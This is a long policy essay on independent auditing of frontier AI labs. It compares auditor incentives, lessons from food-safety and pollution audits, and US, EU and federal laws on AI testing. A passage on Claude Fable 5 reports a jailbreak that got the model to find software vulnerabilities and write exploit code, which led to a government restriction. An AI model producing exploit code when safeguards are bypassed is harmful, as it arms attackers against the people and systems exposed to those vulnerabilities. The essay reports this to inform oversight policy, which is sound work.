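A lab that works with an auditor for weeks will learn how thorough the auditor is. If the lab is free to choose, it may then prefer a less thorough one. Raji and colleagues collected evidence of this from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions station that failed their car. Financial auditors who hope to sell a client other services do worse audits. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditing firms were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

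Requiring companies to change auditors regularly has had mixed results, because a new auditor takes a fresh look at the company but lacks the old one's knowledge of it. This loss of knowledge could be large for AI labs, because few outsiders know how a lab works.

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system for two years. The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supports evaluations of development programs. For 233 of these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies checked a random selection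 of the audit reports, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. The better auditing also led plants to cut their pollution.

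The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The checks may have been essential, and they would be harder to copy for AI, where two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A bonus for accuracy would also be hard to copy, because someone has to know the right answer to award it.

Random assignment also needs a mandate, or something close to one. A lab that invites an audit can turn away an auditor it didn't choose. Labs could agree to accept assigned auditors, but any of them could later withdraw. A mandate could therefore improve private auditing even if it reduced the number of invited audits. Random assignment would still need enough auditors, because choosing between only two firms offers little variety and might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills.

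### Jensen Farms

In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, a score of 96 out of 100. Within weeks, people began dying of *Listeria* infections from its cantaloupes. Meat+Poultry's *Third-party food safety audits under scrutiny* reports that by early 2012 the outbreak had infected 146 people in 28 states and killed 30.

Jensen Farms' distributor wanted the farm audited because shops might ask for an audit, according to Flynn (2011) in *Letter From The Editor*. No government had ordered it. The farm went to Primus Labs, which gave the job to a subcontractor, Bio Food Safety, whose website promised "quality service at an unbelievable price". The subcontractor spent about four hours at the farm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could also use subcontractors to cover gaps in their expertise. That makes sense when few people have the necessary skills,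 but someone has to remain responsible for the quality of the work.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found dirty water pooling around equipment that was hard to clean, and nothing in the wash water to kill bacteria. The auditor had noticed several major deficiencies itself, but it took points off only for breaking FDA regulations, not for ignoring FDA guidance, according to Just Food, a trade publication. A buyer who saw only the score would not have known about these deficiencies. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports that the auditor had also influenced the farm's decision to buy a used piece of equipment that probably contributed to the outbreak. An FDA official called acting as both paid auditor and adviser "an inherent conflict of interest", according to WRVO (2012), a public radio station.

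No state or federal inspector had ever visited Jensen Farms' packing house, and the FDA expected to inspect it only once every five to seven years. Shops relied on the private audit because they had little else. Private auditing failed there without a mandate or much government testing, so the case doesn't support the idea that auditors do better without government involvement.

One outbreak doesn't show how often audits fail, but the auditing company stayed in business after that notorious failure, and another farm it audited was later linked to an outbreak. In August 2013 the company gave a lettuce farm a score of more than 95%. Two months later at least 33 people fell ill, and investigators identified the farm's lettuce as the most likely source, according to Food Safety News' *Auditor Gave Positive Food Safety Reviews to Farms Later Linked to Outbreaks* (2014).

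Flynn suggests that the government certify individual auditors rather than their firms, so that an auditor under pressure to hide a problem could quit and keep their credentials. This could suit AI auditing, where a few experts matter more than the firm they work for. In Raji and colleagues' survey of audit systems, every system where companies choose and pay third-party auditors also has some form of accreditation, so accreditation alone probably isn't enough.

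### Who audits the auditors

American accountants used to review each other's audits. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares the two systems in a model.

An auditor examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The harder the auditor works, the less likely it is to approve a bad project by mistake. A reviewer can then spend money checking an approval, and the auditor pays a penalty if the reviewer finds a mistake. Peer reviewers know the profession, so they get a hint about whether the approval was a mistake before they decide how hard to check. Government inspectors get no hint, but they commit to a level of checking before the auditor starts work.

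The commitment helps because most approvals are correct. A reviewer who waits until after an approval to decide how carefully to check it, and who has no useful hint, sees little reason to be careful. The auditor expects this and works less. The table shows the outcome when the auditor's incentive to avoid mistakes and the reviewer's incentive to find them are both 0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1.

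| Reviewer | Auditor catches a bad project | Reviewer catches it if the auditor doesn't | Bad projects that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer with a useless hint | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| Government inspector | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Peer with a perfect hint | 32% | 80% | 14% |

Suppose the hint either reveals the truth or is useless. Peer review then misses fewer bad projects than inspection does if the hint reveals the truth more than about 27% of the time. Gao and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. It rises when checking becomes more expensive, because a peer is then more tempted to let suspicious cases go, while an inspector has already promised to check.

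For AI labs, the high cost of checking favors government inspectors over peer reviewers. Peer reviewers might know more, but the model doesn't account for the favors they do each other. In a field with only a few auditors, one who reviews another this year may be reviewed next year. A government could combine the two systems by announcing in advance that it will redo part of, say, one audit in five, and hiring outside experts to help. This would also uncover problems that auditors missed, which the clawback depends on.

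Evidence from accounting suggests that inspecting auditors improves their work even when the companies they audit still pay them. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to inspection by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, did better work than auditors it couldn't inspect. But the second group mostly worked for foreign companies, which may differ in other ways. Gao and colleagues also describe the evidence on which system works better as mixed.

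### Three ways to divide the work

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms and nonprofits, under a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and standard contracts would make it harder for labs to shop around. To increase the supply of auditors, Brundage and colleagues want tiered accreditation and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. They also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would create demand without requiring every lab to be audited.

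The most serious objection is that labs could still choose and pay their auditors. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to similar plans for independent verification organizations, including the FRONTIER Act and a Connecticut pilot program that can approve up to five such organizations. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but haven't settled on one. A central fund like the one in Gujarat would answer much of the objection, as long as labs also lost the right to choose their auditors.

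Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the tests for the most serious risks themselves. Government testers don't need the lab's business, so they have less reason to be lenient. But the work would take hundreds of staff, who are hard to recruit because agencies hire slowly and the labs pay well. Hiring them from private auditors could weaken the audits that public testing was supposed to complement. Stein and colleagues reply that the number of tests is manageable because there are few frontier labs. They also suggest that agencies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on when needed. If the government appointed and paid these experts, it would get some of the independence of public testing without employing them all year.

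Public testing is also vulnerable to political control. A private auditor would have been harder to silence than CAISI, and a country that had relied on CAISI for all its testing would have lost its main public source of information.

The Institute for Law & AI prefers requiring labs to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then assess the risks, and they would have to pay for the damage if they missed a dangerous flaw, whereas an auditor may lose some of its reputation. If the insurer hired the auditor, the auditor's client would want to hear about any flaws.

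But insurers may not be able to do this job. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify what customers told them. Insurers of AI labs would need skilled auditors from the start, and would compete with everyone else to hire them.

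Insurance also gives insurers less incentive to prevent the worst disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a disaster that causes $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to pay for extra audits that would only reduce damage above that limit. This makes insurance seem better suited to ordinary harms, such as faulty advice or stolen customer data, than to the catastrophic risks that government testers look for.

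Fathom, a nonprofit that drafts model laws for private verification, divides the risks in a similar way. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for harms to people and property. Fathom thinks competition between verifiers fits the voluntary part better, and leaves open whether to have one verifier or several. A single verifier would stop labs from shopping for a lenient one. But nobody else would be paid to notice its mistakes, and auditors without the contract would lose steady income that could have kept their best people in the field.

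## What current AI laws require and what they leave voluntary

Most laws on frontier AI require labs to publish how they manage risks, but let them decide whether to have an outsider check. Illinois is the main exception in the United States. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, calls the state's annual audit requirement "first-of-its-kind". California regulates auditors without requiring labs to hire one, and the European Union expects outside evaluation but allows exceptions. These laws are too new for anyone to know how they affect voluntary audits, so any claim about that is a prediction based on the type of pressure each law puts on labs.

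### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the legislature passed in May 2026, is now law. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

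Each year the lab must also hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with these duties. The auditor examines the lab's conduct and internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test models, so a lab that followed its own procedures could pass without the auditor testing any.

The lab writes those procedures itself. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including the use of third parties to assess risks, but sets no minimum for any of them. A lab that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. If a lab now promises that an outside evaluator will test every new model, it could change this to using evaluators "where appropriate" to avoid risking a penalty when none is free. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which might be embarrassing. The law could therefore lead labs to promise less outside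 testing, even if they keep inviting evaluators as often as before.

The lab chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the lab can still replace a strict auditor the next year. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, but the Act provides for neither.

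The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. But the lab can forbid the auditor to take notes or copies and require it to read documents on the premises. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the Act, assess the lab's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days the lab publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The lab makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. If officials ask to see the report, the lab can still give them a redacted version, so they may learn little more than the public does.

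Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information after hearing concerns from Senate Republicans, the state agency, a group called Secure AI and Anthropic. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic is one of the labs that auditors will examine, so it helped shape a mandate that applies to it.

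Illinois can't block a release because of what an auditor finds. From January 1, 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement only covers things like ownership and contact details. Failing to file one carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million the first time a developer skips an audit and at most $3 million after that. If an audit cost $3 million, as in some of the earlier hypothetical examples, a developer would save money by skipping the first one and paying the fine. A large developer would probably buy the audit anyway to avoid a public lawsuit, but the fine gives it little reason to buy a thorough one.

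Illinois's audit requirement will probably increase the total number of audits, but replace some voluntary audits that cover the same commitments. A lab that already invites an auditor to check its safety commitments could turn that into the compulsory audit. The number of voluntary audits would then fall, even though the same people were doing the same work. Model tests by invited evaluators should be less affected, because a yearly compliance audit doesn't duplicate them and needn't take up the weeks before a release. These tests might even become more influential, because the attorney general could seek a penalty if an evaluator showed that a lab had broken its own framework.

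### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. It imposes most of the duties in the Illinois law but doesn't require an audit. Large developers must publish a framework and, when they release a new model, summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. SB 53 doesn't give the state power to block a release.

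*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise. The law also requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. This approach is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. So far, though, California has done more to give companies discretion than to verify what they claim. The report says the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and in September the governor ordered a study of whether independent bodies should verify the documents that labs file.

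New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and gives labs 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It doesn't require an independent audit either.

A lab can include voluntary evaluations in its public report under these laws. If five labs report that outsiders tested their newest models and a sixth doesn't, customers and journalists can see the difference. The laws will therefore probably lead to slightly more voluntary evaluations, but not necessarily more thorough ones, because a lab can get a quick test from a friendly evaluator. New York's new office could make shallow testing less useful to labs if its staff learn to recognize it and say so publicly.

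### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws signed on September 9, 2026 regulate third-party auditors of AI. As enacted, the first requires a state agency to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organization (IVO) (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set out how it would suspend an IVO or end its designation for reasons such as weak cybersecurity or a misleading audit report.

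From January 1, 2029, the second law will bar unregistered auditors from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This definition is narrower than "all AI auditors", the phrase a law firm's guide on Mondaq uses to describe who must register. It would probably include an audit of whether a lab follows its SB 53 framework, but not a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, unless the test formed part of such an audit. Evaluators that only test models may therefore not have to register.

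Registered auditors can't examine systems that they helped to design or operate. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who worked at the lab in the previous 12 months and had a significant role in what is being audited. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the lab for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version only bans job negotiations during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the lab afterward still has a reason to be lenient, though a longer ban could have worsened the shortage of auditors.

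The auditor gives its report to the lab, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The report must say what the auditor couldn't assess and where it lacked access, which should help a customer who gets to read it. The auditor must also keep the documents behind its conclusions for 10 years. That could make it hard for one audit to satisfy both states, since Illinois lets a lab forbid auditors to keep copies.

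AB 1405 gives accounting firms an advantage because those that follow their profession's own standards count as meeting the law's independence and reporting rules. They already have staff who know how to check internal controls, so they may take on much of the company auditing and leave model testing to specialists such as METR. This split would reduce duplication, but accountants would need outside help to judge whether a lab's technical safeguards make sense.

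California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, 2026, speeds up both laws. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028, and set up the registry by December 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2029. The order doesn't change the 2029 date for the ban on unregistered audits.

SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to hire an independent verification organization or undergo a covered audit. The two laws may make audits more attractive by helping customers recognize a competent auditor. SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practical, including by accepting earlier audits that met similar requirements. But registration is a burden, and small evaluators may find the paperwork harder than accounting firms do. Overall, the laws will probably lead to slightly more voluntary audits, though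 this depends on whether customers, insurers or courts give weight to the new credentials.

### What an audit is worth in court

The legislature abandoned the drafts of SB 813 that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits, though some accounts describe the bill that way. One early draft made certification by a private body an affirmative defense, so a developer could have avoided liability for personal injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time. This was close to Dean Ball's plan for private governance. A later draft weakened the protection to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

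The enacted law contains neither. It provides only that an audit performed under one of the chapter's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The Mondaq guide calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

An invented example shows how much the change could matter. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of being sued over $200 million of harm and a 50% chance of losing if sued, so its expected liability is $10 million. With the affirmative defense, an audited lab would never lose, so an audit would save it $10 million. If the presumption cut its chance of losing to 30%, an audit would save $4 million. If the enacted wording cuts that chance only to 45%, an audit saves $1 million. A $3 million audit would therefore be worth buying under either draft, but not under the enacted wording unless the lab had other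 reasons to want it.

The stronger drafts would also have given an audited lab less reason to prevent harm that its auditor had missed. The lab would have expected to pay nothing under the first draft and $6 million under the second, compared with $9 million under the enacted law. The enacted law creates a weak incentive to buy audits, but it preserves most of the existing incentive to be careful.

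The enacted wording can also work against a lab. It refers to an audit having taken place, not to the lab having passed it. If the lab ignored an auditor's warning about a flaw, an injured person could use the report as evidence of carelessness. Some labs may therefore prefer not to have a written record of their flaws, while others may worry more about explaining to a jury why they never hired an auditor.

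### California's plan for compulsory testing

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations by November 16 on stricter laws. One option was to place IVOs inside the labs to audit them regularly. The agency consulted four outside experts, and its report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", goes well beyond the laws that Newsom signed in September.

Under the proposal described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu Agency. That would be a large change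 from Illinois, where the lab decides what to withhold from officials.

The plan also covers who picks the auditor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

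That pressure matters more because the plan would let officials order a lab to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would apply while a court reviewed it. An auditor's finding could provide that evidence, but an auditor that depends on the lab for its next contract might not want to look for it. Assigning auditors to labs would remove much of this problem.

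The experts suggest funding CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This could discourage thorough audits. Suppose a lab can meet the law with a $2 million audit or choose a deeper one for $5 million. A 10% surcharge would raise the extra cost of the deeper audit from $3 million to $3.3 million. If the surcharge also applied to voluntary audits, labs would buy fewer of them. A charge based on a lab's revenue could raise the same money without making audits more expensive.

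The recommendations aren't binding. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsroom America says the baseline standards would apply to all AI developers, but UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. Compulsory testing of every small developer would require far more auditors than testing a handful of labs.

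If California adopted the whole plan, compulsory tests would probably crowd out much of the testing that evaluators now do at the labs' invitation. But many of the same people might do the compulsory tests, with better access and less dependence on the labs. Voluntary audits would remain useful mainly for risks that the state's standards didn't cover.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator.

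The expectation of outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Labs can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A lab can skip the outside evaluation if, for the risk in question, the new model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already been through the code's risk assessment. A lab can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and didn't find one. In that case, the lab has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

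The first exception could let a lab make several modest updates without a new outside test, which would save evaluators' time but rely on the lab to judge how similar the models are. Under the second exception, if an American mandate kept the best evaluators busy, more labs could truthfully say that nobody qualified was available, and Europe would get fewer outside evaluations.

The lab chooses and pays the evaluator. The lab then sends the EU AI Office a report on the model that includes the outside evaluators' reports or explains why there are none. The public may see only a summary. The EU's code of practice also asks labs to give some outside evaluators free access to models after release and not to take legal action against them for testing in good faith. This helps researchers who have no paid contract with the lab.

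The EU doesn't require approval before a release, but its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, for example when the lab's documents don't show whether it has complied. The Commission can then require the lab to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with the $1 million that Illinois can seek for a first violation. The Commission has had these enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026.

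Europe's rules will probably encourage outside evaluations (crowding in), because an evaluation helps a lab avoid large penalties and a good report may make the AI Office less likely to test the model itself, much as the EPA inspected companies less after they volunteered. The crowding in will be weaker at labs that don't sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta declined to do in 2025, because they can try to satisfy Article 55 without an outside evaluator.

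### The laws compared

The last column gives predictions, not measured effects.

| Law or plan | Required outside check | Who sees the result | Power to stop a model | What a voluntary audit earns | Predicted effect on voluntary audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028. The lab chooses and pays. | The public and the state, with the lab's redactions | None | It can become the compulsory audit. | Some crowding out of similar audits, little effect on model tests |
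| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None | The public sees the lab's own summary. | None | A mention in the lab's public report | Slight crowding in, perhaps of shallow tests |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None. A lab that wants an audit chooses and pays. | The lab | None | Evidence in court, of uncertain weight | Slight crowding in |
| California's November plan (not law) | Testing by licensed IVOs at every stage. The lab pays, and the state might choose. | State regulators, without redactions | Emergency shutdown | Little for risks that the compulsory tests cover | Crowding out, though compulsory tests may be better |
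| EU AI Act with the code | Outside evaluation by the code's signatories, with two exceptions. The lab chooses and pays. | The AI Office, and perhaps the public in summary | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Evidence of compliance with the Act | Crowding in, if enough evaluators are available |

### Federal proposals

Some federal bills would build up private auditors, while others would have the government test models itself. The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensing alone would probably have the same slight effect as SB 813, because it makes auditors more credible without making anyone hire them. Representative Trahan reportedly plans to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. These would have a larger effect because they would create demand for audits. But if labs still chose their auditors, the number of audits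 would probably rise more than their depth.

Another federal framework would require an evaluation by CAISI, but CAISI couldn't block a release, and the requirement would lapse after a deadline. Under the Gottheimer bill, by contrast, a lab would generally have to act on the NSA's recommendations.

This difference could determine whether government testing crowds out a voluntary auditor. The earlier model of search effort considers the share of each overseer's lone warnings that the lab acts on. If the two shares add up to more than 100%, the overseers' efforts are substitutes. Suppose the lab acts on 40% of its auditor's lone warnings. If it must act on everything the NSA finds, the total is 140%, and the auditor has a reason to search less. If it acts on only 40% of CAISI's lone warnings, the total is 80%, and the auditor has a reason to search more. The model therefore predicts crowding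 out under the Gottheimer bill, at least for tests of the same risks, and some crowding in under the CAISI framework. The weaker mandate would do more to encourage voluntary audits, but that doesn't make it safer, because the lab could ignore even a problem that both overseers found.

Under either proposal, a model could get less testing than it would have without the law if its evaluator had already cut back and the government then missed its deadline. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring an independent evaluation whenever the agency misses its deadline, which would also give evaluators a reason to keep their skills up to date.

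Illinois does not let government testing alone replace its required audit. Section 17 of its Act lets a lab comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if that document also requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. An NSA review or a CAISI evaluation wouldn't be enough. A version of the FRONTIER Act with compulsory audits might be, and a lab could then avoid paying for two similar audits. But if Congress overrode state law with a bill that required only government testing, labs would no longer have to buy the Illinois audit, even if the federal tests checked none of the same things.

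## What has happened at AI labs as government testing has grown

The US government had testing agreements with two frontier labs in 2024 and with five by May 2026. Private evaluators kept working at the two labs that the government had tested longest, so government testing hasn't driven them out completely. It's much harder to tell whether government testing increased or reduced their work, because so much else changed. In 2026 the government forced a leading model offline, AI agents attacked real organizations, and states passed new laws.

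### From two labs to five

The body now called CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI will evaluate models before release and conduct other research. CAISI can also test models after release, and developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

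Testers learn much more from a model without safeguards. If the public version refuses to write an attack, they can't easily tell whether the model is able to write one. A lab that has built a secure way to give CAISI a model without safeguards could offer a private evaluator the same access at little extra cost. It could also decide that giving one outside organization this access is enough.

The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on models the public has never seen. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Labs can withdraw at any time, and CAISI can't delay a release.

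The labs had political reasons to take part. Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed in *Kicking the Tires* that labs give CAISI two or three weeks with a powerful new model before releasing it. They doubted that the president could legally require this, but thought labs might agree because a voluntary system was the most likely way to avoid a compulsory one. The Next Web interprets the agreements similarly, and adds that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

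Government tests can also make a lab's claims more credible, which reduces its need to pay a private evaluator to confirm them. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April because of its hacking abilities, some people dismissed the decision as publicity. UK AISI then found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Ball and Frazier cite this result as outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

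Still, the private evaluator METR could also test models before release at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece from early May (Hatheway, 2026). These two labs also had the longest history of government testing. That testing might have made them more comfortable with outsiders, or they might have been more open to outside testing from the start. Hatheway adds that METR receives computing credits from labs it works with, and that organizations without a relationship with a lab often can't get full access.

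Private assessments were also fairly shallow. In January 2026, about 17 months after the first federal agreements, Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside assessments lacked features that are standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. So government testing hadn't yet led to deep private audits, although nobody knows how deep they would have been without it.

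Labs' written promises were weak as well. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a lab could use outside evaluators regularly and still score badly. Repeating the exercise as new laws take effect would show whether labs promise more or less outside scrutiny. This matters because, as Stelling and colleagues note, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a lab violates its own framework.

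### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, less than two weeks after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

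The order, published on the White House website, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the voluntary 30-day access applies to those. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the order spreads responsibility for testing among several national security bodies rather than giving CAISI the central role.

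Testing under the order covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives evaluators that study deception or biological risks little reason to stop, but it could delay them. The government gets its 30 days with a model before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". If private evaluators count as trusted partners, they have to wait until the government has finished. The order doesn't define the term, but it says that partners with early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which seems to describe banks and power companies better than METR. A cautious lab might make its evaluators wait anyway, especially after the White House reportedly asked UK AISI in September to wait its turn.

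### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to restrict its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for cyberdefense.

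On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. The department withdrew the controls on June 30 in a letter described in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the change. Fable returned on July 1.

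The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

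This account comes mostly from Anthropic. The company says the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organizations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that gets around the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed. When someone found one, neither the government testing nor the private testing protected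 the lab.

The episode supports the idea that private findings have more effect when a government can act on them. Amazon's researchers weren't Fable's auditors, but their report led to the most drastic action the government had taken against an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Private evaluators now know that a single jailbreak might take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Whether this makes them search harder depends on whether they welcome that outcome. The auditor in the earlier example would not, because it loses K whenever the government blocks a release.

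### Does the order work as an approval system?

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, the policy writer behind the private governance plan discussed earlier, argued that its voluntary program was really compulsory. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026), he says that events proved him right and calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He cites the Fable suspension and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to only a small set of American companies at the government's request. He also complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a lab must do to get a model approved.

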